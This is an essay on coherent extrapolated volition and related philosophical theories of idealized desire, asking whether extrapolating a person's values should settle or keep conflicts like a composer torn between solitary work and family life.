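# Should value extrapolation resolve or preserve a person's inner conflicts?

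## What value extrapolation is and how the original proposal treats a divided person

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge and more time to think, in order to act on it. The idea is still mostly theoretical. It interests people who think about very capable AI because the two obvious ways of instructing such a system both seem flawed. An AI that follows requests literally will carry out mistaken ones, and if it is given a fixed list of values instead, it will disregard whatever its programmers left out. The best-known scheme is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, proposed in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes and act where they agree.

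A person has an inner conflict when they have wants or values that they cannot satisfy together, or when holding one means rejecting another. More knowledge would resolve some of these conflicts, but others might survive any amount of reflection. Whoever designs the extrapolation then has to decide whether to settle the conflict, keep it, let the two sides bargain, or hand the choice back to the person.

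Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his volition, which is what he would want if he knew which box held the diamond. An AI can't observe Fred's volition directly, so it would need a procedure for working it out from his brain and the facts. Yudkowsky calls this procedure "the dynamic". A more descriptive name is *idealization procedure*, since it is the specified process of learning, thinking and self-change that turns the actual person into the one whose wishes count.

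In the box example, the extrapolation is so short that people skip over it and just say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then gives a longer case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and the different people he might become along the way would probably write different AIs. But some of Fred's present wishes already apply. He would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

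Philosophers developed the basic idea long before anyone wanted to program it. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), started with the example of a man who drinks champagne that is sure to disagree with him. He proposed that a person's good on the whole is what he would desire now if he foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and fully realized them in imagination. His competing impulses would combine, like forces, into one "resultant desire". Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, applied this idea to whole plans of life. He held that the best plan is the one a person would choose after careful reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive vivid exposure to the relevant facts and logic, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In 1986, Peter Railton turned the idealized person into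 an adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. A fully informed Lonnie would see that he is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that he should want clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want, because the informed self's wants for himself are a poor guide. For instance, the informed self has no use for more information, but Lonnie does. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that people should defer to informed desires because information gives them a more accurate idea of what their options would be like. These theories remain in dispute, and recent critics include Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

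Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 use the term personal CEV for Yudkowsky's idea applied to a single person. It is similar enough to the philosophers' theories to share some of their problems, such as David Sobel's objection that one person's idealized selves at different times may give conflicting advice. But a theory of what a person's good *is* has to be right in every case, while personal CEV is only a way for an AI to learn about that good, so it can be useful even if it is imperfect. Muehlhauser and his co-author also think that CEV for humanity might need at least a partial answer for individuals first. Yudkowsky chose not to start with individuals. He argued that a humanity-wide procedure could later decide to give each person their own, whereas separate individual procedures would have no way to revise the rules for how they interact. His 2004 paper therefore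 never sets out personal CEV as such, and only makes some remarks about single minds while discussing humanity as a whole.

### Four kinds of inner conflict

Consider Ana, a composer. She wants long stretches alone, when she answers no messages and forgets meals, because her best music comes out of them. She also wants close family life, with its interruptions, and not out of duty. Each takes time and attention that the other needs. She has thought about this for years, has tried putting each one first, and knows pretty well what she gives up for each. She would refuse a pill that removed either wish.

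Many conflicts look like Ana's from outside but are much easier to resolve, some because they rest on a factual mistake. Lonnie wants to feel better and wants milk, and he thinks milk will help only because he doesn't know he is dehydrated. If Ana were torn because she wrongly believed that her children resented every hour she spent in the studio, one frank conversation might end the conflict. Sobel's reason for idealizing applies fully to conflicts like these. But the actual Ana already has most of what idealizing could give her, since she knows what both lives are like.

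In other conflicts, the person disowns one side. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but also wish the craving gone. That wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences or how to revise them, and it opposes the craving.

Ana's meta-preferences favour neither of her wishes, or they favour both. Hers is a *stable conflict* if she endorses both wishes and reflection would remove neither. The second condition is hard to check, because years of human thought are not ideal reflection and she might still reach a definite answer. Earlier philosophers noticed that reflection can end without settling a choice. *Deliberative rationality* (2014), a reference entry on Rawls, retells his example of a traveller whose aims favour Paris and Rome equally, Paris for its famous museum and Rome for its famous church. Rawls thought people eventually reach "incomparable aims between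 which we must choose". He also assumed that a person can consistently rank any two plans or be indifferent between them. Railton allowed that an idealized adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, and he readily accepted that the person's good would then be plural. Neither account quite describes Ana. The traveller could settle the choice with a coin toss, but that would not work for Ana, because she cares a great deal about the result and has wishes on both sides.

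A person can also be conflicted about how to reflect. Suppose that in some moods Ana thinks she should settle the question alone with her scores, where she thinks most clearly, and in other moods she thinks a decision about her family is not worth much if she makes it alone. Each wish tends to be stronger in the setting it leads her to favor. Learning more facts about music or children will not settle where she should do her thinking.

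### Muddle, spread and distance

Yudkowsky describes an extrapolated wish with three measures, which he admits are ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation's result is. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that are random or that nobody can compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, if you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain indignantly that you wanted it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

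Ana's conflict could count as muddle or as spread. It would be muddle if a single extrapolated Ana, with everything thought through, would miss her family while in the studio and miss the studio while at home with her family. Yudkowsky counts as muddle any situation where a person is "damned if you do and damned if you don't". Her case resembles the banana case only loosely, though, because the person with the banana stops wanting it on getting it, while Ana still wants her studio when she is in it. The conflict would be spread if some of the possible future Anas settled on music and others on family, each at peace with the result. Yudkowsky does not discuss a case like hers, but the distinction matters because he mostly wants to keep options open where he finds spread, and he gives the wish less weight where he finds muddle.

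### The clauses, one by one

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a single sentence, in what he calls poetic terms. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, among other changes. He then explains each clause.

The earlier diamond example also illustrates *knew more*, but a variation complicates it. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled here. So what a person wants can be unclear even when it depends on a simple question of fact, if the person refuses to consider how that fact would matter.

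*Thought faster* covers thinking longer and thinking better. For example, you plan an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, but with another week's thought you would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. This clause could help a divided person, because some conflicts exist only because the person hasn't thought of a way to reconcile their wishes. With another week's thought, Ana might find a way to arrange her year that mostly satisfies both of her wishes, without having to give up either.

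Yudkowsky addresses inner conflict directly in the phrase *were more the people we wished we were*. He writes that everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could. (A *part* here means a cluster of wants and values that can be treated as one side of a conflict, not necessarily a separate mind.) His example is Fred, who hates a man called Steve and has decided to murder him. Fred says he has to because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that this reason is a rationalization of his hatred. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. Celestial beings are a myth of Fred's people, so the AI extrapolates what happens to this hope once Fred learns that, and finds that it still grows stronger over the years. The AI then extrapolates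 a Fred with less hatred, who repudiates the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, so he does not expect the present Fred to agree if told.

That verdict rests on several facts about Fred that all support the same answer. He rejects killing from hatred on principle, he wants to be free of hatred, and he would still want this after losing the false belief that accompanied it. He has no opposing ideal of being more hateful. If Fred also had a code of honour that made it contemptible to let go of a grudge, and that code survived further knowledge as well as his other ideal does, the clause would no longer give an answer, because he would wish to be two incompatible kinds of person.

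The last step of the argument, that Fred is glad after the AI reduces his hatred, would also be weak on its own. Ana may be just as glad afterwards if the AI reduces her love of solitary work, or if it reduces her attachment to her family instead. Sidgwick had noticed this difficulty. He thought one of the worst effects of some kinds of conduct is that they change what a person is inclined to want, so that a man can live and die without regret as a contented pig when he might have been something better. The absence of later regret therefore proves little about which course was good. Fred's case avoids this problem because he asked for the change in advance, whereas Ana has not asked for either change.

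Yudkowsky acknowledges that the wish to be better does not always simplify matters. If you are unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia, extrapolation narrows the spread. But if you are unsure what kind of person to be, that fundamental uncertainty can affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. Ana's situation is closer to this second case, so on Yudkowsky's account the clause may widen the spread.

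*Had grown up farther together* rules out extrapolating the person you would become if you made all your decisions in a padded cell. People predictably shape one another, and the extrapolation should include that. The requirement is sensible, but it involves a choice about the surroundings in which a person reflects, and someone with a conflict over how to reflect would dispute that choice.

Two further clauses concern the extrapolation itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means that the procedure should count only the desires and aspects of your personality that you would want it to count. The AI asks whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out his volition. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* means that the procedure can rewrite or replace itself. Asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser would be circular, so Yudkowsky starts from your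 current self and asks how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster. The person who gave that answer is then asked to define it again, and so on, while the procedure keeps track of the growing distance. This works as long as the person does not contest the first step. Few people mind knowing more, but Ana's two sides disagree about whether to think in solitude or in company, so they would start the extrapolation from different places.

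### Wishes that do not settle

CEV is known mainly for its two remaining clauses. Yudkowsky wants humanity's volition *where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* and *where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*. Extrapolations converge when different routes reach the same result, while wishes cohere when people can act on them together without defeating one another.

Yudkowsky describes what CEV should do when volitions fail to converge. If possible futures hinge on decisions that people have not yet made, it should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. When readers asked how CEV forces volitions to cohere, Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't, and that the AI might find nothing that humanity coherently wants. He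 still expected a good deal of agreement, because many disagreements come from wrong guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, impulses that people would like to play a smaller role, or decisions they would not want the procedure to count. Fred's hatred is an example of the last two.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many individual volitions that are free of muddle and spread on the point at issue and that meet no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and it decreases as more people disagree, though muddled disagreement reduces it less. This differs from a majority vote, since Yudkowsky thinks a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

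Yudkowsky adds that coherence should be easier to counter than to create, because stopping something needs less justification than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. That is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance, muddle and spread should all weaken "do this" faster than they weaken "don't". Yudkowsky states the rule for humanity, but it can also be applied to a single person. If a far-off Ana reports that she gave up her family and that it was worth it, for reasons the present Ana cannot grasp, she would have little standing to direct the present Ana, though she would have a good deal of standing to stop her from taking a particular irreversible step if she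 strongly objected to it.

Yudkowsky withdrew some of his support for the rule a few pages later, because he had come to think that he had mixed up two purposes. CEV could be a "Nice Place to Live", a set of arrangements under which people spend their lives, or it could be an initial dynamic, a first program to find out what arrangements people want. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belong to the former and demoted them to "auxiliary dynamics", which might still appear in the first program, but only if they did not clog it. He worried that if the starting rules require everyone to compromise, people must compromise even on how to get rid of compromise, and a bad first draft becomes nearly impossible to replace. So a strong enough agreement might have to be able to rewrite the procedure outright. He also listed as auxiliary the idea that CEV should set a small number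 of background rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone. He guessed that people would want such protections, but he did not build them in. In the questions and answers at the end of the paper, he still insisted that CEV should not force an answer out of incoherent wishes.

Yudkowsky later discussed CEV in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. By then he regarded CEV as too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI. He writes that the AI should ignore the places where extrapolated volitions fail to cohere. For example, if people coherently want not to be killed by a paperclip-making machine but want different pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the toppings. If volitions fail to cohere everywhere, he thinks the designers have probably chosen a silly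 way to construe a volition and should reconsider it.

Yudkowsky then turns to a single person with inconsistent preferences. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits those choices, but Yudkowsky thinks it's clear that you can still help. You could offer all three at once and see which one the person picks. You could measure which pizza they would enjoy most and give them that. You could let them choose their own toppings and check that the pizza isn't poisonous. Or you could work out what they would ask of you if they learned what circular preferences are and that they had some. If that last answer varied wildly with how you explained the concept, you would fall back on one of the other methods. Yudkowsky thereby concedes a form of *path dependence*, which means that the result of reflection depends on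 the order in which facts, arguments and experiences arrive, and he responds by no longer relying on reflection for that question.

Little of this applies to Ana beyond letting her choose and keeping the poison out. She has two strong wishes and no settled ranking of them, rather than circular preferences. She already knows she is divided, so telling her would change nothing. Measuring her enjoyment would produce a winner, but by a standard she has not accepted, since she does not value either the music or the family chiefly for enjoyment.

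Yudkowsky also gives examples of how *not to* help. It would be unhelpful to refuse to deal with the person, or to give them green peppers because you like green peppers. It would also be unhelpful to give them pepperoni if they are vegetarian, even though it would taste best to them. This last example resolves an inner conflict between appetite and principle in favor of principle. Yudkowsky doesn't argue for that resolution, presumably because it seems to need no argument. But the example goes further than those of Fred and Steve, because Fred wants to be rid of his hatred, while a vegetarian can be comfortable with liking pepperoni and still refuse to eat it.

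On the same page, Yudkowsky names three directions of extrapolation for a single person: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater "reflectivity", which means more self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. He grants in a parenthesis that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others. That question bears on Ana more than anything the page says about pizza. The same parenthesis appears in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, and neither page answers the question. Sometimes the answer is easy. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes a man pinned under a boulder who must cut off his own hand or die. He cannot bear to do it, but would want himself to do it if he could step back and reflect dispassionately. Most people will side with the part of him that wants to live.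 Ana's case is harder, because more self-control could mean either staying at her desk when she hears the children come home or leaving it.

### Does CEV keep only what converges?

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper defines coherence across people and does not require one person's wishes to agree with each other, so Ana can remain torn between her two wishes. If nearly everyone, Ana included, wants to be free of some disease, that wish coheres, whatever else she is torn about. The complaint that CEV keeps only what converges, and would therefore discard whatever in a person stays divided, is mostly a misreading of the paper, though the name invites it.

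Ana's inner division can reduce her influence on the questions it touches. Suppose humanity's volitions lean toward a background rule that makes loneliness impossible. Part of Ana would welcome the rule, and part of her would fear losing the long silences in which she works. If the procedure treats this conflict as muddle, her opposition counts for less than that of a hermit who has never wanted company. This is odd, because she has probably thought harder about solitude than the hermit has. But the definitions leave unclear whether her opposition would in fact count for less. Yudkowsky also says that a more settled philosophy strengthens a wish, and a considered refusal to give up either of two goods might qualify as settled.

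Declining to act on a wish also differs from erasing it. The people with different tastes in pizza keep their tastes. As the proposal is written, an AI that found no answer in Ana would leave the matter with her, and she would go on composing and coming home late with both wishes intact. Erasing a wish would conflict with the motive for the proposal. Yudkowsky objects to programming an AI with a short list of values because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and people would scream wherever the AI disregarded a drive missing from the list.

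The complaint is partly right, because the rule about leaving options open covers only divisions that remain after extrapolation. By then the procedure has set aside the desires that people would not want it to count, moved them toward the people they wish to be, and perhaps given them more self-control. If any of those steps favours one of Ana's sides, the extrapolated Ana is no longer divided. The AI then finds no spread and no muddle, so it has no reason to wait, and it acts on only one of the two wishes the real Ana still has. In Fred's case, Yudkowsky supported that result with evidence about what Fred himself wanted to become, but the text does not require a designer to gather as much evidence every time.

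The design also somewhat favors agreement. Yudkowsky would let designers try more than one plausible definition of "want" in search of one that gives a coherent output. The search must be small, stop at a satisfactory answer, and never manufacture coherence where none exists, and someone must check the result. Still, a designer who searches for definitions under which people agree will tend to pass over those under which they disagree. Years later, in a comment under the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky made a stronger demand than any he had made of Fred in 2004. He wrote that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, a single consistent scoring of outcomes, and that extracting one from a messy human mind is hard. He thought well of using a parliament of a person's possible selves to turn several volitions into one coherent output.

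The demand becomes pressing in personal CEV. Coherence as Yudkowsky defined it does not apply there, because there are no other people whose wishes could agree or disagree with Ana's. A designer who wants one answer from her has to supply a rule for reaching it, because the 2004 paper does not contain one.

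## The case for resolving inner conflict

The simplest rule for getting one answer from Ana is to resolve her conflict. A procedure could do that in two ways. It could remove one of her wishes, as Yudkowsky's extrapolation removes Fred's wish to kill Steve. Or it could keep both wishes and settle how much each counts, so that the extrapolated Ana always knows which should give way. Ranking two wishes is much milder than removing one, and some arguments for resolving conflict support only ranking.

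### Conflicts that come from mistakes

Many inner conflicts exist only because the person is wrong about something, either in the world or in their own mind. These conflicts would end if the person learned the truth and thought it through. Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want under those conditions, so an AI should treat these conflicts as settled rather than preserve the person's confusion out of respect.

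This is hard to dispute within its limits, and it applies to more than Lonnie's craving for milk. Learning facts can change what people want for its own sake, as well as their choice of means. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, imagines finding out that his taste for dangerous sports frightens the people he loves. He did not take up the sports as a means to anything, so he has no faulty plan to correct. But he cares more about not frightening them, which gives him a reason to get rid of the taste itself. Self-knowledge has a similar effect on Fred. Once he sees that his talk of protecting people is a cover for hatred, he loses the only reason for the murder that he was willing to defend.

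Even if full information and good reasoning would end many conflicts, the argument covers Ana only if they would end hers too. The philosopher Michael Smith defended a similarly strong claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994), although he was writing about morality and mostly about agreement between people. He held that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it, and that all fully rational agents would want the same things in the same circumstances. Following Bernard Williams, he counted an agent as fully rational if they had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and deliberated correctly.

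Correct deliberation matters most. Smith thought that people create and destroy desires mainly by looking for a systematic justification of them. You ask whether some more general desire would make sense of your particular desires, and whether adding it would make the whole set more coherent and unified. The method resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. Hubin illustrates it with two people who want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that they would accept as relevant, find none, and end up wanting everyone to flourish.

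If Smith were right, Ana would arrive at the same desires whether she began her reflection alone in the studio or at the kitchen table with her family, because every fully rational agent would. That would eliminate the spread in her extrapolation. Agreement alone would not eliminate the muddle, since all rational agents might want the same two things that compete for the same hours, and only the demand for unity could help with that conflict.

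Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, found no good reason to expect the convergence. Taste is the obvious difficulty, since nobody thinks perfect reasoning would lead everyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith's answer was to treat a person's preferences as part of their circumstances. He prefers beer and you prefer wine, but you can both agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar that serves good wine. Sobel considers this move clever and a real strength of the theory, but it works only for preferences that people regard as mere tastes.

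Sobel borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants himself not to be cruel even if he should come to want to be. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share all their ideals. Not all ideals are moral. Some people want to dress fashionably even in a future where they no longer care to, and don't think others are irrational for not bothering. Gibbard calls an ideal *existential* when it is a choice about what kind of person to be and the person making it doesn't believe it is rationally required. Sobel points out that on Smith's view, becoming fully rational would have to either eliminate all such ideals or show their holders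 that they were rationally required after all.

By Gibbard's test, if Ana's love of composing were a taste, she would not mind losing it, and taking a pill to remove it would be a reasonable way to end her conflict. She refuses the pill because she does not want to become someone who could happily never write another bar, and she feels the same about her family. So she has two existential ideals, and she does not think people who live without either are irrational. For convergence to end her conflict, reason would have to show that anyone in her position should put music first, that anyone in her position should put family first, or that nobody should have such ideals.

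Smith was optimistic partly because, he said, moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. Sobel replied that much of this agreement had other causes. Some of the arguments contained errors of fact or logic, and some people could not object to them. Often the parties already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, or the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to being right. Smith would need examples of very different cultures that came to agree because of facts and logic. The same caution applies to one person's life. If most composers with children no longer feel torn at sixty, they may have worked out the right answer, or they may be tired or their children may have left home.

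Hubin's main objection is more damaging when only one person is involved. He calls one set of desires an *admissible successor* of another if a person can move from the earlier set to the later one only by losing false beliefs, gaining relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. His *underdetermination thesis* is that at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors. Given how Smith describes deliberation, Hubin thinks the thesis is almost certainly true. Different general desires can make equally good sense of the same particular ones, just as many theories can fit the same finite set of observations.

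Ana's desires look like such a set. She might conclude that she wants above all to make something worth keeping, and that evenings at home matter largely because they leave her rested and give her something to write about. Or she might conclude that she wants above all to be close to other people, and that the music matters as the best thing she has to give them. Each account covers most of her particular wishes but requires her to play down a few, and she could reach either without believing anything false. If both are admissible, then before she deliberates there is no fact about what the fully rational Ana wants.

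Hubin also doubts that more unified desires are better ones. Suppose he wants strawberries, raspberries and oranges, and wants to avoid blackberries and tangerines. His desires would be more unified if he wanted all the berries and neither citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what error he is making now. This example concerns tastes, though, and it is more reasonable to demand unity when someone holds a principle. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing but makes an exception for Steve, it is fair to ask him what relevant difference sets Steve apart.

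Thirty years after the book, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, called his original defence of convergence a failure. He does not answer Sobel there, but gives a different reason, which he credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each brings all their convictions into balance and carefully considers the other's premises before rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges actions by principles that people could justify to one another. Smith would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them reasoned from good premises, but he was relying on convergence to establish what is desirable.

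Smith now defends a much narrower convergence. On his account, an ideal agent reliably does what they have most reason to do, which is possible only if neither they nor other agents undermine their future abilities. So he argues that all ideal agents want everyone to be able to learn about the world and get what they want, and also want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Beyond these two shared desires, ideal agents may live very differently from one another, and each may live differently at different times. Smith says he was wrong to require rational agents to agree about non-moral reasons.

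If Smith's new argument works, it would strengthen the verdict on Fred, even if Fred's code of honour tells him to keep his grudge. Under Smith's narrower convergence, no ideal version of Fred would want to kill Steve, however much he valued the code, because killing Steve would destroy every ability Steve has. The argument would help much less with Ana's conflict. Her reasons to help her children rule out neglecting them, but once she has met that minimum, Smith now leaves choices like the one between more music and more evenings at home to the individual. His ideal agents also sometimes face a conflict between their desire to help and their desire not to interfere, and Smith expects them to keep both desires and balance them according to their strength.

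### The divided will

Even if Ana is making no mistake, someone could still argue that her division is bad for her, because people govern themselves only when they fully support the desires that move them. A person who is on both sides of a conflict cannot fully support either desire, so whatever they do, they act against part of their own will. Since people want to govern themselves, an extrapolation that improves them by their own standards should leave them undivided. The premises come from Harry Frankfurt's "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) and "The Faintest Passion" (1992). He was not writing about extrapolation, so the conclusion about it is an addition to his argument.

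Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, gives a late statement of the view. People, unlike other animals, can step back from their desires and take a position on them. He argues that a desire alone gives you no reason to act, and that you first have to decide whether to accept it as your own or reject it. Accepting it, which Frankfurt calls *identifying* with it, means giving it some place in your priorities, however low, while a rejected desire gets none. He imagines having a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but he does not really want to kill his son and has no reason at all to do it. Frankfurt thinks it would be absurd to say that he has a weak reason outweighed by stronger ones.

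For Frankfurt, a person's will is free when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. They are *wholehearted* when no higher-level desire opposes it. This seems to lead to a regress, because a person could always ask whether they endorse their endorsement. In 1987 Frankfurt replied with the example of checking a sum, described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on his work. Someone who has checked a sum several times may become confident that further checks would give the same answer, and then it is not arbitrary to stop. A decision to identify with a desire can be final in the same way. In his later work, according to other MIT OpenCourseWare notes, he no longer thought a decision was enough, since a person cannot escape ambivalence by an act of will.

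In "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will, for two main reasons. The first is that ambivalent people defeat themselves, since they oppose part of their own will whichever way they act. The second matters more for value extrapolation. If someone's attitude to their own inclinations is unsettled, it may not be true that they prefer either option, or that they like both equally. An AI looking for this person's real preference would then be looking for something that doesn't exist. Frankfurt's later lectures more gently describe ambivalence as part of the human condition, too common to count as pathological except in extreme forms, but he still holds that restoring unity solves the deepest problem that self-reflection creates.

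Frankfurt's account fits Fred well. Fred already disowns his hatred, so if it drives him to murder, it does so against his will. Frankfurt calls such a desire "outlawed and disenfranchised", and its strength gives it no authority. An AI that ignored Fred's hatred would be following a decision Fred himself had made, or would make once he stopped deceiving himself.

Ana may not be ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense at all. In "The Faintest Passion" he required both sides of the conflict to belong to the person's own will, as Ana's do, and to be opposed by their nature, not only because of circumstances. Ana's wishes compete because her time is limited. With more hours in the day, she would compose and also come home for dinner. She is wholeheartedly in favour of both her music and her family, but she has no settled priority between them. Frankfurt had already distinguished conflicts like this,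 over which desire should come first, from conflicts over whether a desire should have any place, in 1987. He thinks people need to know how important the things they care about are relative to each other, which supports ranking Ana's wishes but not removing one.

Ana would be truly ambivalent if part of what she loved about solitude were needing nobody, and part of what she loved about her family were that she couldn't do without them. Having more time would not reconcile these loves. Frankfurt's diagnosis would then apply to her, but it would still not settle what an AI should do. He says that the unity he has in mind is purely structural and implies nothing about what the person wants, so a wholehearted hermit is as unified as a wholehearted mother. Ana could not resolve the conflict by choosing, either, since Frankfurt holds that people cannot stop loving something merely by deciding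 to. An AI that removed one of her loves would be making a change that she could not make by choice and has not asked for.

### The Rat Man

In "Identification and Identity" (2001, reprinted in *Self to Self*, 2020), J. David Velleman uses one of Freud's patients to argue against Frankfurt that rejecting a part of oneself can itself be the illness. The patient, known as the Rat Man, was Ernst Lanzer, a Viennese lawyer whose case, Dulley explains, became the standard example of obsessional neurosis. Lanzer could not shake off the thought that the woman he loved and his father, who was already dead, would be tortured with rats. He also undid his own actions. He once moved a stone out of the road so that the woman's carriage would not hit it, and then felt compelled to put it back.

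Freud traced the illness to Lanzer's repressed hatred of his father, which existed alongside a love that he fully accepted. Velleman argues that Lanzer had done roughly what Frankfurt recommends. He sided with his love and treated his hatred as something foreign, but the hatred continued to affect him in forms he could not recognize. Velleman thinks Lanzer was made ill by the way he dealt with his mixed feelings, rather than by the feelings themselves, and would have done better to admit the hatred as his own, so that the two feelings could mix and moderate each other. Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness attracts people because they wish they could get rid of unwelcome feelings by disowning them.

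A defender of Frankfurt can answer that rejecting a desire is different from hiding it from yourself. A wholehearted person may still have the opposing desire, as long as they are fully resolved about where they stand on it. Lanzer would not admit his hatred, so he never took a stand on it and was not wholehearted. His illness therefore shows at most that a failed attempt at unity can do harm. This is a good reply to the case as Freud described it, but it is harder to use because Frankfurt's own later description of rejecting a desire sounds a lot like Lanzer. He compares it to an immune response, which may happen without our awareness and sets up "barriers of repression and inhibition".

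Another possible answer comes from the same lectures, where Frankfurt praises what Spinoza called acquiescence to oneself. This means accepting being moved by the desires that move you, perhaps without enthusiasm. A recovered Lanzer could accept that he both loved and resented his father, and be at peace with that. This brings Frankfurt much closer to Velleman. But it also weakens the case for resolving conflict, because if a person can be wholehearted about having mixed feelings, unity no longer requires giving up either feeling. Ana could then be as unified as anyone while her two wishes went on competing. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, doubts that wholeheartedness leaves enough room for mixed feelings, arguing that ambivalence is part of one important kind of forgiveness.

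The Rat Man's case matters for how an AI should interpret a person's meta-preferences, because Lanzer's all opposed his hatred of his father. If asked whether he wanted to hate his father, he would sincerely have said no. A procedure that looked only at which desires he endorsed would have treated his hatred like Fred's and discarded it, without examining what it was about or what else in him depended on it. Extrapolation would still have an advantage over what Lanzer did, since it could reduce the hatred in its model of him, while he could only repress it. It would also give the extrapolated Lanzer the self-knowledge he lacked. But an AI that removes what a person disowns before showing them what it is would repeat Lanzer's mistake of rejecting a feeling without understanding it.

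The treatment of Fred is fairly defensible here, because Yudkowsky's AI examines his hatred before it extrapolates a Fred with less of it. If Steve had once done something to Fred that deserved anger, Fred would have a reason to keep some of his anger, but no reason to kill anyone.

### Acting for someone who is divided

The last argument does not depend on any fault in Ana. An AI that acts on her behalf has to make many choices, and its actions will work against each other unless a consistent ranking of outcomes guides them. That ranking should be hers, not one the AI invents. So the extrapolation has to produce a single consistent ranking from her values, even where they conflict. Doing nothing also has consequences, since Ana's children will have grown up in fifteen years whether or not she has made up her mind.

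In a comment under the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy student who advises a programmer to make a chess program play good moves, meaning wise, well-informed moves that don't later turn out to be bad. The advice is correct but useless, because the programmer needs a test that a computer can run, such as whether a move leads to a position that counts as won. The programmer can then start to approximate that test, even if no computer is fast enough to apply it perfectly. "Do what Ana would want on reflection" resembles the student's advice until someone says how to compute it.

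Yudkowsky then sketches a method in which the AI builds a model that predicts what the person will decide, separates the model's values from its beliefs, replaces the person's beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If someone is about to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water, the original model predicts that they will drink it, but the corrected model predicts that they won't, because they want water and the AI knows the glass contains bleach. He calls this *construing a volition*. In simple cases, it resolves conflicts that come from mistakes, as the argument from error recommends.

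The method may still not produce the coherent utility function that Yudkowsky demands of a rational agent. He doubts that supplying perfect knowledge or running the model forward in time would be enough. In another comment, he cites the finding from behavioural economics that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. They therefore value the same outcome differently depending on where they start, and experimenters can use this to lead them into circular preferences. The standard objection to circular preferences is that someone who has them will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they began. Yudkowsky would convert these reactions to gains and losses into consistent values for the outcomes themselves.

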